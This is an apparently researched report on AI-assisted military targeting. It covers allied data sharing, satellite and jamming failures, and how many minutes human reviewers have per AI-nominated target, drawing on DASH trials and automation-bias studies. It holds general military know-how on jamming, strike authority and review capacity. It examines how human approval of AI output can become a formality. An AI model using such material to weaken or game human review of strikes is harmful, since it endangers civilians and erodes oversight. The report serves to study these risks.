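Dutch and American staff could examine the same school at the edge of an occupied town and reach opposite conclusions about it. Tollast and colleagues fear this kind of conflict between unconnected systems.

| | Dutch system | American system |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | An aid organisation reports 40 people sheltering in the basement | Intercepted signals and video of men unloading drone parts |
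| **Date of evidence** | Tuesday evening | Monday morning |
| **Recorded position** | The main entrance | The sports hall, 70 metres away |
| **Label** | Civilian risk | Drone workshop, valid target |

Both entries may be correct. The militants may have set up their workshop on Monday, and the families may have arrived the next day. If the two systems are not connected, American staff can approve the strike without learning of the families, and the Dutch may find out about the strike from the news.

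Connecting the systems can reveal the conflict only if the software recognises that the two entries describe the same compound. Because the entries have different names and positions 70 metres apart, the software may treat them as neighbouring compounds. A shared list of buildings with one identifier for each compound would solve this, but somebody would have to keep updating it as the war changes the town.

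Staff then have to establish what "civilian risk" means. The Dutch may have put the school on a no-strike list, restricted attacks to certain hours or noted a high casualty estimate. The American software needs to preserve these distinctions because each entry calls for a different response. Under NATO procedure, if the task force has formally restricted the target, the restriction must specify who may lift it, and a lower headquarters cannot override it.

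The lawyers may also disagree, since the US does not accept NATO's rule on when a protected building comes off the no-strike list. They would have to settle whether the building still functions as a school before they could apply that rule. Under either view, the commander cannot ignore the families. Protecting them could mean another drone flight, a smaller weapon aimed at the sports hall, or no strike.

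The problem is hardest if the Dutch report comes from a secret source. Dutch officials may refuse to release it, and the people who need the warning would then not see it on a common platform. The officials could instead release only a notice that civilians may be present, with a Dutch officer's contact number. The notice would not prove that anyone is in the basement, but it would give the American commander a reason to check. Because objections to a strike usually reveal less than target data, allies who cannot agree to share their targets could start by sharing objections.

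A common platform may also discourage allies from making separate assessments, which are useful when someone compares them. If the Dutch had worked from the American entry from the start, they might never have recorded a different view.

### Caveats, treaties and shared blame

A state can most easily enforce a national caveat on something it physically controls, such as an aircraft, which it can keep on the ground. But an ally keeps its copy of shared data even if the state later objects. The state can stop sending more, but it relies on the ally to observe limits on data already sent, or on software tags to enforce them.

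Allies also differ in the treaties they have joined. Britain, France and Germany have joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets, while the US and Poland have not. The convention allows its members to fight alongside states that use these weapons, but forbids them to expressly request cluster munitions when the choice of munition is exclusively theirs.

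A German observer who asks an American battery for fire can probably leave the choice of shell to the Americans. The position changes if an officer in a German headquarters selects American cluster shells because matching software ranks them first among all allied weapons in range. Software for a mixed force therefore needs to account for the nationality of the person choosing the weapon as well as that of the battery.

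States that supply intelligence may also share responsibility for unlawful strikes that use it. Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for helping another commit an unlawful act if it knows the circumstances and could not lawfully commit the act itself. Lawyers disagree about whether the helping state must also intend to assist the violation. A state would not normally be responsible for sharing a routine image that an ally later misuses, but it might be if it kept sending images after a series of unlawful strikes.

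In 2017, German Tornado jets photographed a school near Raqqa in Syria for the international coalition against Islamic State, according to German media, and the coalition bombed it soon afterwards. Displaced families were living there, and Human Rights Watch documented at least 40 civilian deaths. Germany did not drop the bombs, but its images were part of the intelligence available to the coalition.

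A shared platform could make such questions harder to avoid. If a state that supplies images can see which targets its allies develop from them, it can object before a strike, but it will also find it harder to claim later that it did not know. Some governments may prefer to see less for that reason, which would remove one of the system's best safeguards.

### When an ally stops sharing

In early March 2025, after a public argument between Presidents Trump and Zelensky at the White House, the US paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. The American satellite company Maxar also suspended Ukraine's access to images it supplied through a US government programme. The US resumed sharing intelligence on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

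Ukraine still had Delta and its own drones and commanders throughout the pause. Near the front, a drone crew could still find a howitzer and send its location to a battery. American intelligence mattered more for distant targets and for warning of missile attacks, where Ukraine had fewer substitutes. Russian troops advanced quickly in the Kursk region that week, but they had already been pressing the Ukrainians there, so the pause cannot explain the whole retreat. A state that runs its own software can still lose much of the information on its map when an ally withholds intelligence. The same would apply to NATO's MSS if Washington stopped sharing American intelligence with the alliance.

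Later that year an ally reportedly withheld intelligence from the US. Britain had long helped the US find boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean so that the Coast Guard could stop them. In September 2025 American forces began destroying such boats and killing the people on board. CNN reported in November that Britain had stopped sharing some of this intelligence because officials believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the report false, and Britain does not usually comment on intelligence matters.

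If CNN was right, the same kind of information about a boat's position that had once led to an arrest could now lead to a missile strike. A tag such as "not for targeting" is meant for this situation, but it would have worked only if Britain trusted the Americans to keep it in place. Sending nothing was a surer way to prevent strikes, but it meant losing arrests as well.

The pause in March deprived a country under attack of help it needed, while the reported British decision was an attempt to prevent unlawful killings. Both relied on the power to withhold data, which no NATO member has offered to give up. A common platform that removed this power would protect allies from sudden political pressure, but it would also prevent a state from withdrawing its help on legal grounds.

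### One command in Korea, two in Japan

The US arranges command differently with its two main allies in East Asia. With South Korea it has a Combined Forces Command, which an American general has led since its creation in 1978, with a South Korean general as deputy. In a war, the command would direct the forces that both countries assign to it. Its commander answers to both governments through a joint military committee, rather than to Washington alone. South Korea has controlled its own forces in peacetime since 1994, and the two countries have agreed that a South Korean general should eventually take over the combined command.

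Under the 2015 US-Japan defence guidelines, the two countries' forces coordinate closely, but each remains under its own national chain of command. Japan created a Joint Operations Command in March 2025 to direct its army, navy and air force together, which gives American commanders a clearer counterpart. The new command does not give either country authority over the other's weapons.

If American and South Korean forces find a North Korean missile launcher during a war, one headquarters can rank it against all the other targets and assign it to whichever country's unit is best placed. The staff train together and use common plans. South Korea can still object through the committee, but the normal wartime process leads to a single decision.

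American and Japanese headquarters must agree on which country will strike a launcher, so that they don't both fire at it or each leave it to the other. Japanese law also allows force only in response to an attack on Japan, or an attack on a close partner that threatens Japan's survival. Japan may therefore be unable to strike a launcher that American forces are free to attack.

The Korean arrangement is faster once both governments have agreed to fight, and it suits an alliance that has prepared for decades to face a single enemy on the peninsula. It also ties South Korea more closely to decisions by an American-led headquarters. Japan's separate chain of command gives it more freedom to refuse, but its dependence on the United States limits that freedom. It has ordered 400 American Tomahawk cruise missiles to strike distant bases and launchers, and it relies heavily on American intelligence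 to find such targets.

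## What happens when communications fail?

An ally can choose to stop sharing data, but links also fail when an enemy jams them, a supplier restricts them or a missile hits the equipment. Under hierarchical command, a unit without a link cannot get approval for a strike. Under distributed command, it may still have the authority to strike, but it stops receiving what neighbouring units have seen.

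### What carries the data

Target data usually crosses several layers of equipment between the sensor and the weapon, and each layer fails in its own way.

| Layer | What it carries | What it depends on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Radios and tactical data links** | Voice, drone control, video, positions of targets and friendly forces | Antennas within range, free frequencies, shared encryption keys | Jamming shortens the range, then breaks the link |
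| **Satellites** | Orders, map updates and video over long distances | Ground terminals and the operator's consent | The operator restricts service, or an enemy jams signals or destroys terminals |
| **Cloud data centres** | The combined picture, archives and large AI models | Power, cooling and cables | Work moves to another site or stops |
| **Edge computing** | Local copies of maps and lists, detection software | Batteries, small processors and the last update | It keeps running, but its data ages |

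Tactical data links such as Link 16 let machines exchange short, standard messages about, for example, an aircraft's identity, position and speed. Hills and the curve of the Earth limit their range unless an aircraft relays the signal.

A jammer transmits noise on the sender's frequency until the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a drone 10 kilometres from its pilot and 1 kilometre from an equally powerful jammer receives the noise at 100 times the power of the pilot's commands. Link 16 counters this by hopping rapidly between frequencies, which forces the jammer to spread its power across them. As a link gets worse, video usually freezes first. Short messages last longer because they need little capacity and radios can repeat them.

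Edge computing reduces the need for a communications link. A drone that uses its onboard computer to recognise a launcher can send the coordinates instead of streaming video, and a unit can keep a copy of the target list on its own computer.

### Jamming and satellite links in Ukraine

In May 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and they stressed the strength of Russian jamming. Both sides have since turned to drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, and to software that steers a drone onto a chosen target after the signal drops. When the software is steering without a signal, the pilot cannot call off the attack if civilians appear in the last few seconds.

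Starlink, the satellite internet service of the US company SpaceX, is harder to jam because its terminals aim a narrow beam at the sky. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown* gives this as one reason both Russia and Ukraine came to rely on it. But on 24 July 2025 a software failure cut the service worldwide. According to Forces News, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, reported at 22:41 that Starlink was down along the entire front, and later that it had returned by 01:05.

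Brovdi wrote that missions continued that night without a video feed. If the outage cut only the relay to headquarters, pilots could still see their targets by ordinary radio, but their superiors could not. If it cut the pilots' own video, nobody could check the target before impact. In The Standard's *Ukraine says Starlinks global outage hit its military communications*, the Ukrainian developer Oleksandr Dmitriev calls reliance on cloud services for command a "huge risk" and urges a move to local networks. His warning carries some weight because his own system gathers video from thousands of drone crews in one place.

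Russian units lost access to Starlink in February 2026, having obtained their terminals through unofficial imports. According to The Insider, Ukraine first had the signal blocked for terminals moving faster than 90 km/h, then announced a list of approved devices, for which its soldiers register through Delta. SpaceX cut off unlisted devices on 5 February, according to OSW (2026), a research centre in Warsaw. In TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*, a Ukrainian government centre claims that Russian assaults stopped. But OSW recorded Russian gains in Kostiantynivka and around Kupiansk in the same period, so any pause was partial. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, estimates that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40 per cent less effective.

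Eight months later, on 14 October 2026, restrictions began to cut Ukrainian drones off from Starshield, SpaceX's military service, at speeds above about 160 km/h. The threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and then rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026) reports dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds. A drone flying at 160 km/h covers almost 900 metres in 20 seconds. Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps told NV that it had cancelled some missions near Huliaipole (*Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h*, 2026).

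Three officials said the order to limit Starshield came from the White House, which was in dispute with Kyiv over strikes on Russian refineries (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). Hallas reported on 24 October that full service had returned (*Starshield systems unlocked in Ukraine after military restrictions*, 2026). By mid-November President Zelensky was again complaining that limits hampered the interception of Russian drones (Scripps News, *Zelenskyy warns Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine’s energy defenses ahead of winter*, 2026). Europe had no ready replacement (The Straits Times, *As Ukraine struggles with Starlink and US satellite data*, 2026).

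A link that resists jamming therefore does not protect against its operator. Dispersing command among brigades also helps little if they all use the same supplier.

### Attacks on terminals and data centres

On the first day of the 2026 war, Iran destroyed two satellite terminals at the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain, as satellite images published by Good Morning America show. The Space Review identifies them as a type that gave US forces high-capacity, near-real-time links. US forces still struck hundreds of targets a day for weeks, so other routes must have carried enough data, at least for a campaign with many targets prepared in advance.

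In early March Iranian drones also hit commercial data centres. Amazon confirmed in Fortune (2026) that they had "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon divides each region into zones so that customers can switch zones when one fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the attack disabled two of the three UAE zones at once, so the standard recovery plans did not work. Amazon told customers to restore their systems from remote backups. At the end of April it still expected repairs to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

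The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, but Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, could not establish whether Iran's strikes on the company's data centres affected that work. Iran later claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, which Dubai denied, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*. Amazon's public status page did not confirm another claimed strike in Bahrain in July, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

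### Hart's command rheostat

Mike Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal, argued for distribution in a September 2025 article for JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power. In Iraq and Afghanistan, allies could send surveillance data to another continent for analysis because their enemies could not seriously threaten aircraft, satellites or networks. Hart expects an equally strong opponent to attack all of these. NATO struggled to deal with 20 to 30 targets a day even in Libya in 2011, where it faced a weak state.

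Hart wants to give ships, aircraft and ground units as much computing power as possible, so they can keep finding targets after losing contact with headquarters. In one scenario, a Swedish corvette, a Norwegian F-35 and Finnish troops share what they see in the Baltic, then update the central system when they can.

Authority would also vary with the situation, an arrangement Hart calls a "command rheostat". Senior leaders would keep tight control in a confrontation short of war, or when striking a target might provoke nuclear escalation. In a major war, lower units could attack artillery or missile launchers immediately. The system would also have to support "complete autonomy" when conditions demanded it, with software choosing the weapon and directing the attack.

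Hart is a senior adviser to Oracle, which sells cloud computing to governments and could profit from such a system. The article cites no trial to support its claim that digitisation could increase capacity more than tenfold without extra staff. Its warning about central systems has better support, because the 2025 outage and the strikes on data centres both showed how much can fail at once. But a force can protect its data by keeping copies in several places, without changing who approves strikes.

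The rheostat is least convincing when a ship loses contact with headquarters. If leaders agree to a ceasefire and tighten control, a ship they cannot reach stays on the looser setting. Hart does not specify how long a setting should last or what should replace it when it expires. Losing contact also does not justify removing people from the decision, because the corvette still has a captain on board.

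Tollast and colleagues want ministers to delegate most strikes, but they are unsure how dispersed units would keep to a common plan if they operated in radio silence and could strike at ever greater distances. Such units might cut their own links to avoid detection, so a force can face this problem even when its equipment works.

### Iran's isolated units

Advocates of central control fear that an isolated unit will act on old information and that nobody will be able to call it back. Iran may be an example. American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader and the head of its Revolutionary Guards, and the Guards gave junior ranks more power to respond, according to RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*.

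On 1 March 2026 drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman and injured a foreign worker, The Jerusalem Post reported. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the attack was "not our choice". He said military units had become isolated and were acting on "general instructions given to them in advance", according to Ada Derana's *Iran FM* (2026). On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to the Gulf states and announced a conditional halt to strikes on them, but missile and drone attacks continued, according to Arab News' *Strikes continue despite Iranian president’s apology* (2026).

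Iranian officials contradicted this account. Eghtesad Online's *Iran denies any attack on Omani soil* (2026) reports that the General Staff denied attacking Oman at all, and Khaleej Times' *Iran's president says his remarks were 'misinterpreted by enemy'* (2026) reports that Pezeshkian soon said the enemy had misinterpreted his remarks. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* argues that the 137 missiles and 209 drones reportedly fired at the UAE on the first day point to coordination. But units could have fired that salvo under a plan made before the war, so it does not show who was in charge a week later.

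Blaming isolated units was also convenient for Iran's government, which wanted to limit its quarrel with Oman. Giving units authority in advance may have helped Iran keep firing after its leaders died, but it also let surviving officials deny responsibility for what those units did.

### Six hours without a link

A unit that loses contact can normally still carry out a strike that a commander has already authorised, unless the order has expired. Any authority delegated to it for a class of targets also remains in force. But it cannot get a new decision from above, so it has to hold back if expected civilian harm exceeds its own limit or if it needs an ally's consent under a national caveat.

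Suppose a battery is allowed to attack missile launchers when it expects no more than two civilian deaths, and it keeps a copy of the no-strike list on its own server.

| Time | Headquarters | Battery |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Sends version 41 of the no-strike list | Receives version 41 |
| 08:20 | Loses contact | Loses contact because of jamming |
| 09:10 | Adds a grain store where an aid agency has moved 60 patients, creating version 42 | Still has version 41 |
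| 11:30 | Has no knowledge of the sighting | Finds a launcher beside the store; its software shows no restriction |
| 11:40 | Cannot intervene | Estimates no civilian deaths and strikes |
| 14:20 | Receives the battery's log | Receives version 42 |

If headquarters changed the list for this area 12 times a day on average, the battery would miss about three changes in six hours. The legality of the commander's decision depends on the information reasonably available at 11:40, so the strike may have been lawful if the crew used its drone to look for people around the store. Much of the responsibility would then fall on whoever let the battery fire near buildings for hours without an updated list.

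That authority could have lapsed an hour after the last update, while authority to hit launchers in open fields continued. The battery would then have had to hold its fire on this launcher, and the launcher might have fired. Headquarters could also have reserved the link's remaining capacity for warnings. A change to the list might take 100 bytes, which a slow radio at 1,200 bits per second can send in under a second. Even poor video needs several hundred times that rate.

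If a shell destroys the battery's server, the battery's record of the strike is lost with it, and headquarters has nothing from after 08:20. An attack drone usually destroys any images stored on board when it explodes. The software must also keep a log, which the early NGC2 prototype did not.

Once the link returns, staff have to reconcile the battery's records with those at headquarters. If the software replaces version 41 with version 42, an investigator will see a strike at 11:40 on a site listed since 09:10, and the battery will appear to have ignored the list. To avoid this, the system should record when headquarters made each change, when the battery received it and which version the commander used. Version numbers help check the time stamps, because jamming satellite navigation can also disrupt clocks that rely on it. Before the battery fires again, its staff need to check every remaining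 target against version 42.

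## Does human review still work at hundreds of targets a day?

Most armed forces that use AI in targeting say that a person approves each strike. Even when the communications link works, that person may not have time to check the target. People who study or use these systems disagree about how much the approval is worth, which depends on what the reviewer can find out in the time available.

Optimists expect software to take over copying, sorting and comparing so that people can concentrate on difficult cases. Dennis Williams, a Canadian air force captain who took part in a US experiment, thought AI would free up time for "the human aspects of warfare", as Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Software can also process far more data on each target than a person could read. Tollast and colleagues accept that, in theory, this could make identification more certain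 and estimates of civilian harm more accurate.

Sceptics reply that volume turns approval into a formality. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*, a 2026 opinion piece in Military Times, argues that someone whose only task is to approve a machine's actions stops paying attention and eventually loses the skill to supervise it. It compares this with the case of the Therac-25, a 1982 radiotherapy machine whose automation made it faster and easier to use. The machine later gave several patients massive overdoses, and its operators had become used to dismissing its error messages.

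### How many minutes per target

Suppose a headquarters has ten reviewers on duty at all hours, which takes about 30 people working eight-hour shifts. Together they have 14,400 minutes a day. If they did nothing but review targets, they would have this long for each one:

| Targets a day | One reviewer per target | Two reviewers per target |
|---|---|---|
| 340, the average US rate in the first 38 days of the Iran war | 42 minutes | 21 minutes each |
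| 1,000, roughly the US total on the first day | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes each |
| 3,000, the number one European general wants to identify | 4.8 minutes | 2.4 minutes each |

At a few hundred targets a day, ten reviewers could do a fairly thorough job. At 3,000 a day, they could compare a recent picture with the label on the file, but they could hardly find out who lives in a block of flats. Real reviewers would have less time, because they also have to eat, brief their commander and hand over to the next shift. Targets also arrive in bursts, and a launcher that may drive away in twenty minutes has to be reviewed before any warehouses already in the queue, even if there are 15 of them.

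Reviewers can spend less time on simple targets than on hard ones, and the optimists' case depends on this. If 900 of 1,000 targets are simple, such as tanks in open fields, and take five minutes each, the reviewers have 99 minutes for each of the other 100. That is long enough to request new images or talk to a lawyer. At 3,000 targets a day, with the same proportions and the same number of reviewers, the 2,700 simple cases take 13,500 minutes and leave three minutes for each of the 300 hard ones. The headquarters would need three times as many reviewers to keep the same standard, or it would have to rush the simple cases.

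Someone also has to decide which cases are simple. If software does the sorting, a dangerous case mislabeled as simple may never get a careful review. Outdated intelligence, the probable cause of the Minab school strike, could make a school look like one of the simplest cases.

### When a second reviewer helps

Suppose that 20 of the day's 1,000 nominations are wrong, and that a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones. One reviewer lets through an average of four. A second reviewer who works independently catches 80 per cent of those, which leaves 0.8, and a third would leave 0.16.

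This only works if the reviewers make different mistakes. If both rely on the same false record and miss the same four errors, all four get through, and adding more reviewers who use that record would not help. Most cases probably fall in between. If no reviewer can detect two of the 20 errors, and each reviewer still catches 16 of the 20, two reviewers let through about 2.2 errors on average.

A second review also takes time away from the first. If halving the time per review lowers the catch rate from 80 to 60 per cent, two independent reviewers let through an average of 3.2 errors out of 20, compared with four for one unhurried reviewer. If both miss the same errors, eight get through. A commander who orders a second signature without adding staff could therefore make the review worse while making it look stricter.

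### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has compared people and AI on planning tasks in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers work with the battle managers who would use their tools, then test the results. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that after the first trial, in summer 2025, the Air Force said AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

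In July 2025, DASH 2 tested how well software could match weapons to targets already identified. Seven teams had two weeks to build their tools. Major General Robert Claude said human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds. But some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, so a reviewer would have needed some expertise to notice them.

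The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It also mentions a case in which only 70 per cent of recommendations were valid, though one adjustment would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. The official account and Claude's could both be true if the human planners also made many mistakes, or if some tools were much better than others.

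Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to review one company's output. The software would have to rank the solutions and show the commander a handful, so people would need to check the ranking as much as the solutions.

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, American, British and Canadian personnel faced a wider range of problems, including moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting warship. The AI tools took less than a minute to produce a plan, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable.

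Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, qualified these figures in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the human planners under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems. One participant was an enlisted airman with only two years' training. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of real systems, and the company with the best tool had carefully reformatted the briefing data for its software. The organisers added the effects of weather by hand. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out.

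DASH 3 still supports the optimists' argument that reviewers have fewer errors to find if software drafts better plans than tired people do. But the published results do not show how often operators noticed the tool's bad plans. A plan can also be "viable" and still target the wrong building.

High accuracy may make reviewers less careful. Someone who approved everything from the best DASH 3 tool would have been right 97 times in 100 and had little reason to look for the other three. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Air Force officials welcomed the operators' growing trust in the DASH tools, but trust improves review only if it matches the tool's reliability. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some outputs "about 80% solutions", a sensible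 view for someone who then finishes the plan herself.

The Air Force has continued the experiments, testing multiple AI tools for battle management in a May 2026 trial, according to DefenseScoop. In a later trial, a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) quotes that trial's research lead, Elizabeth Frost, as saying that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental capacity. Frost had workload data from the trial, so her claim is better supported than the usual promises. The freed capacity helps oversight only if crews use it for checking rather than for handling more targets.

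### How readily people accept bad advice

In 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured automation bias directly in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each as friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser was fully trained or still learning.

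*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found that people with a moderate background in AI were the most easily swayed by its advice. They changed their answer about 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct. The participants were members of the public, so the study is better evidence about the general pattern than about targeting staff.

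Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 236 | 702 |
| **Correct answers in practice** | 77% | 52% |
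| **Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice** | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| **Switched to the AI's wrong answer when its advice was wrong (adjusted estimate)** | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| **Counted as rejecting the AI's correct advice** | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow the AI into a mistake, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested. These results are encouraging for armed forces that want training to solve the problem, but the study cannot separate the effect of West Point's training from the kind of people who go there, and the two surveys took place three years apart.

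The last row is weaker evidence of distrust than it seems. The study counted participants as rejecting correct advice if they kept their original answer. The advice was correct in only about half the rounds, so 44 per cent of all rounds would be nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. Many participants had probably identified the aircraft correctly from the start and had no reason to switch.

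The conditions were also easier than those in a targeting cell. Participants looked at ten pictures in a survey that took about 12 minutes, so the experiment did not test how people perform after reviewing hundreds of files on a night shift. They committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas Israeli analysts reportedly start from Gospel's suggestion. On the other hand, officers who know that people may die might take more care than cadets earning a small course bonus. Kahn and colleagues want researchers to test non-commissioned officers and more experienced officers next.

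Researchers can also learn little about language models from tests with aircraft silhouettes, because language models can give reasons for their answers. Those reasons can help a reviewer spot a mistake or make a wrong answer more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite research that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The DASH 3 organisers saw no invented facts in the tools' output, but Ohlund remained wary of language models that had not learned military jargon.

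### Patriot and Aegis

An organisation can adopt procedures that rely too heavily on machines, whatever its individual staff are like. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both use radar to track aircraft and missiles, and guide interceptors towards them. Both have a semi-automatic mode, in which the system identifies threats but a person has to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it.

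The Army encouraged Patriot crews to rely on the system. Its guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Training consisted largely of drills, and crews remembered Patriot's successes in the 1991 Gulf War. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot misidentified allied aircraft in two incidents that killed three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had the final decision, as users of decision-support systems do, and confirmed the mistaken identification.

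Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant after 2003, attributes the Patriot incidents to a mix of human and machine failures. Reviewers of the incidents also criticised the displays, so neither better software nor better training would have been enough on its own.

The Navy relied more on its sailors. Several qualified people help identify each radar contact on an Aegis ship, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty, and advised crews to have other aircraft look at an unidentified contact. If there was no time, crews were to assume the contact was an enemy.

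Despite this scepticism, a worse disaster followed in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before.

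The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on a few accidents rather than error rates, and the Navy manual was written three years after the Vincennes disaster. Patriot crews also faced ballistic missiles, which left less time for debate. Still, the two systems were similar enough to show that organisations can use much the same automation very differently. The comparison also suggests that telling crews to distrust the machine is a poor way to stop them trusting it too much. Under stress, the Vincennes crew needed a reliable way to check their own beliefs as well as the computer's output.

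### Better review under central and local command

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research favouring designs that make people question the software's output and verify it independently. A commander could require the reviewer to confirm each target with a source that did not contribute to the nomination, preferably before seeing the software's conclusion. A higher headquarters can choose among satellites, intercepted signals and aircraft, but its staff must know which database each report came from. A unit near the target can often send its own drone, which gives it a fresher view but perhaps only one kind of evidence.

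Independent checks use scarce equipment. If each one takes 20 minutes of drone time, 1,000 targets a day would keep 14 drones in the air around the clock, not counting flights to and from the targets. Tollast and colleagues expect the sensors that can confirm targets to be in high demand. Forces will probably have to use these sensors first where a mistake would do the most harm.

Reviewers should take longer over sensitive targets. This suits hierarchical command, since a difficult case can go up to a staff with more analysts and lawyers. Under distributed command, units need simple rules for what to refer upward, such as any occupied building or any target last confirmed more than a day ago. A tired officer can apply such rules without relying on the software's confidence score. Tollast and colleagues give the example of a mobile phone mast that enemy drones may be using but that friendly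 forces and civilians also need. A battalion under drone attack has an obvious reason to destroy the mast, while a higher headquarters is more likely to consider what else depends on it. Reviewers should also give the slower check to a few random targets that the software classed as simple, in case it classed some of them wrongly.

Limiting the number of targets approved each day protects the time for all of this. If every review had to last at least 15 minutes, ten reviewers working around the clock could approve no more than 960 targets a day, or 480 with two reviewers per target. Headquarters can enforce that limit easily when every target goes through the same queue. The commander would then have to add reviewers or decide which targets could wait. Forces would need an exception for urgent threats, and commanders would have to keep it narrow, or most dynamic targets would soon qualify.

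Distributed command spreads target reviews across more people instead of sending them all through one queue. If 100 brigades shared Ukraine's reported 2,000 targets a day equally, each would approve 20, or one every 72 minutes, while a single headquarters would have to approve one every 43 seconds. But a brigade may have nobody who can interpret a radar image or estimate the effect of a bomb on the house next door, so limits would have to reflect each unit's staff as well as its number of weapons.

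Checks also work only if commanders want them. The 20-second reviews that officers described in Gaza suggest this, although Kahn and colleagues think reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Output goals can push staff towards hasty reviews, since a commander who has to report the day's total of targets has a reason to see every rejected one as a loss. Tollast and colleagues found goals of the form "XX targets in XX time" in slides for Britain's Digital Targeting Web, and criticise them for rewarding what is easy to count.

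Sampling does not delay any strikes. Each day, a separate team could take 50 of the 1,000 nominations at random and spend an hour on each without seeing the original decision. That would take 3,000 minutes, about a fifth of the time ten reviewers have. If 20 nominations a day are wrong, the team has a 36 per cent chance of picking none of them on any one day, but less than a 2 per cent chance over four days. Sampling can therefore expose a recurring fault, such as an outdated database, within about a week, though usually too late to protect the people in the first building struck because of it.

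A central headquarters already has the files that such a team would need. Distributed units would have to upload theirs, with a record of what the reviewer saw and how long the review took. Staff from another brigade could then recheck them. Both kinds of force could also plant false targets among the real ones during exercises and count how many their reviewers catch. The DASH trials would be a convenient place to start because they have trained observers and simulated battles.

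## Do hierarchies or distributed networks catch more errors?

Hierarchies and distributed networks each catch some mistakes that the other tends to miss. Staff at a higher headquarters can compare a target file with many other sources, but most of them have never seen the place it describes. A drone crew can see who is standing in the yard but may not know that an aid agency registered the building last week.

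### One mistake copied, or many small ones

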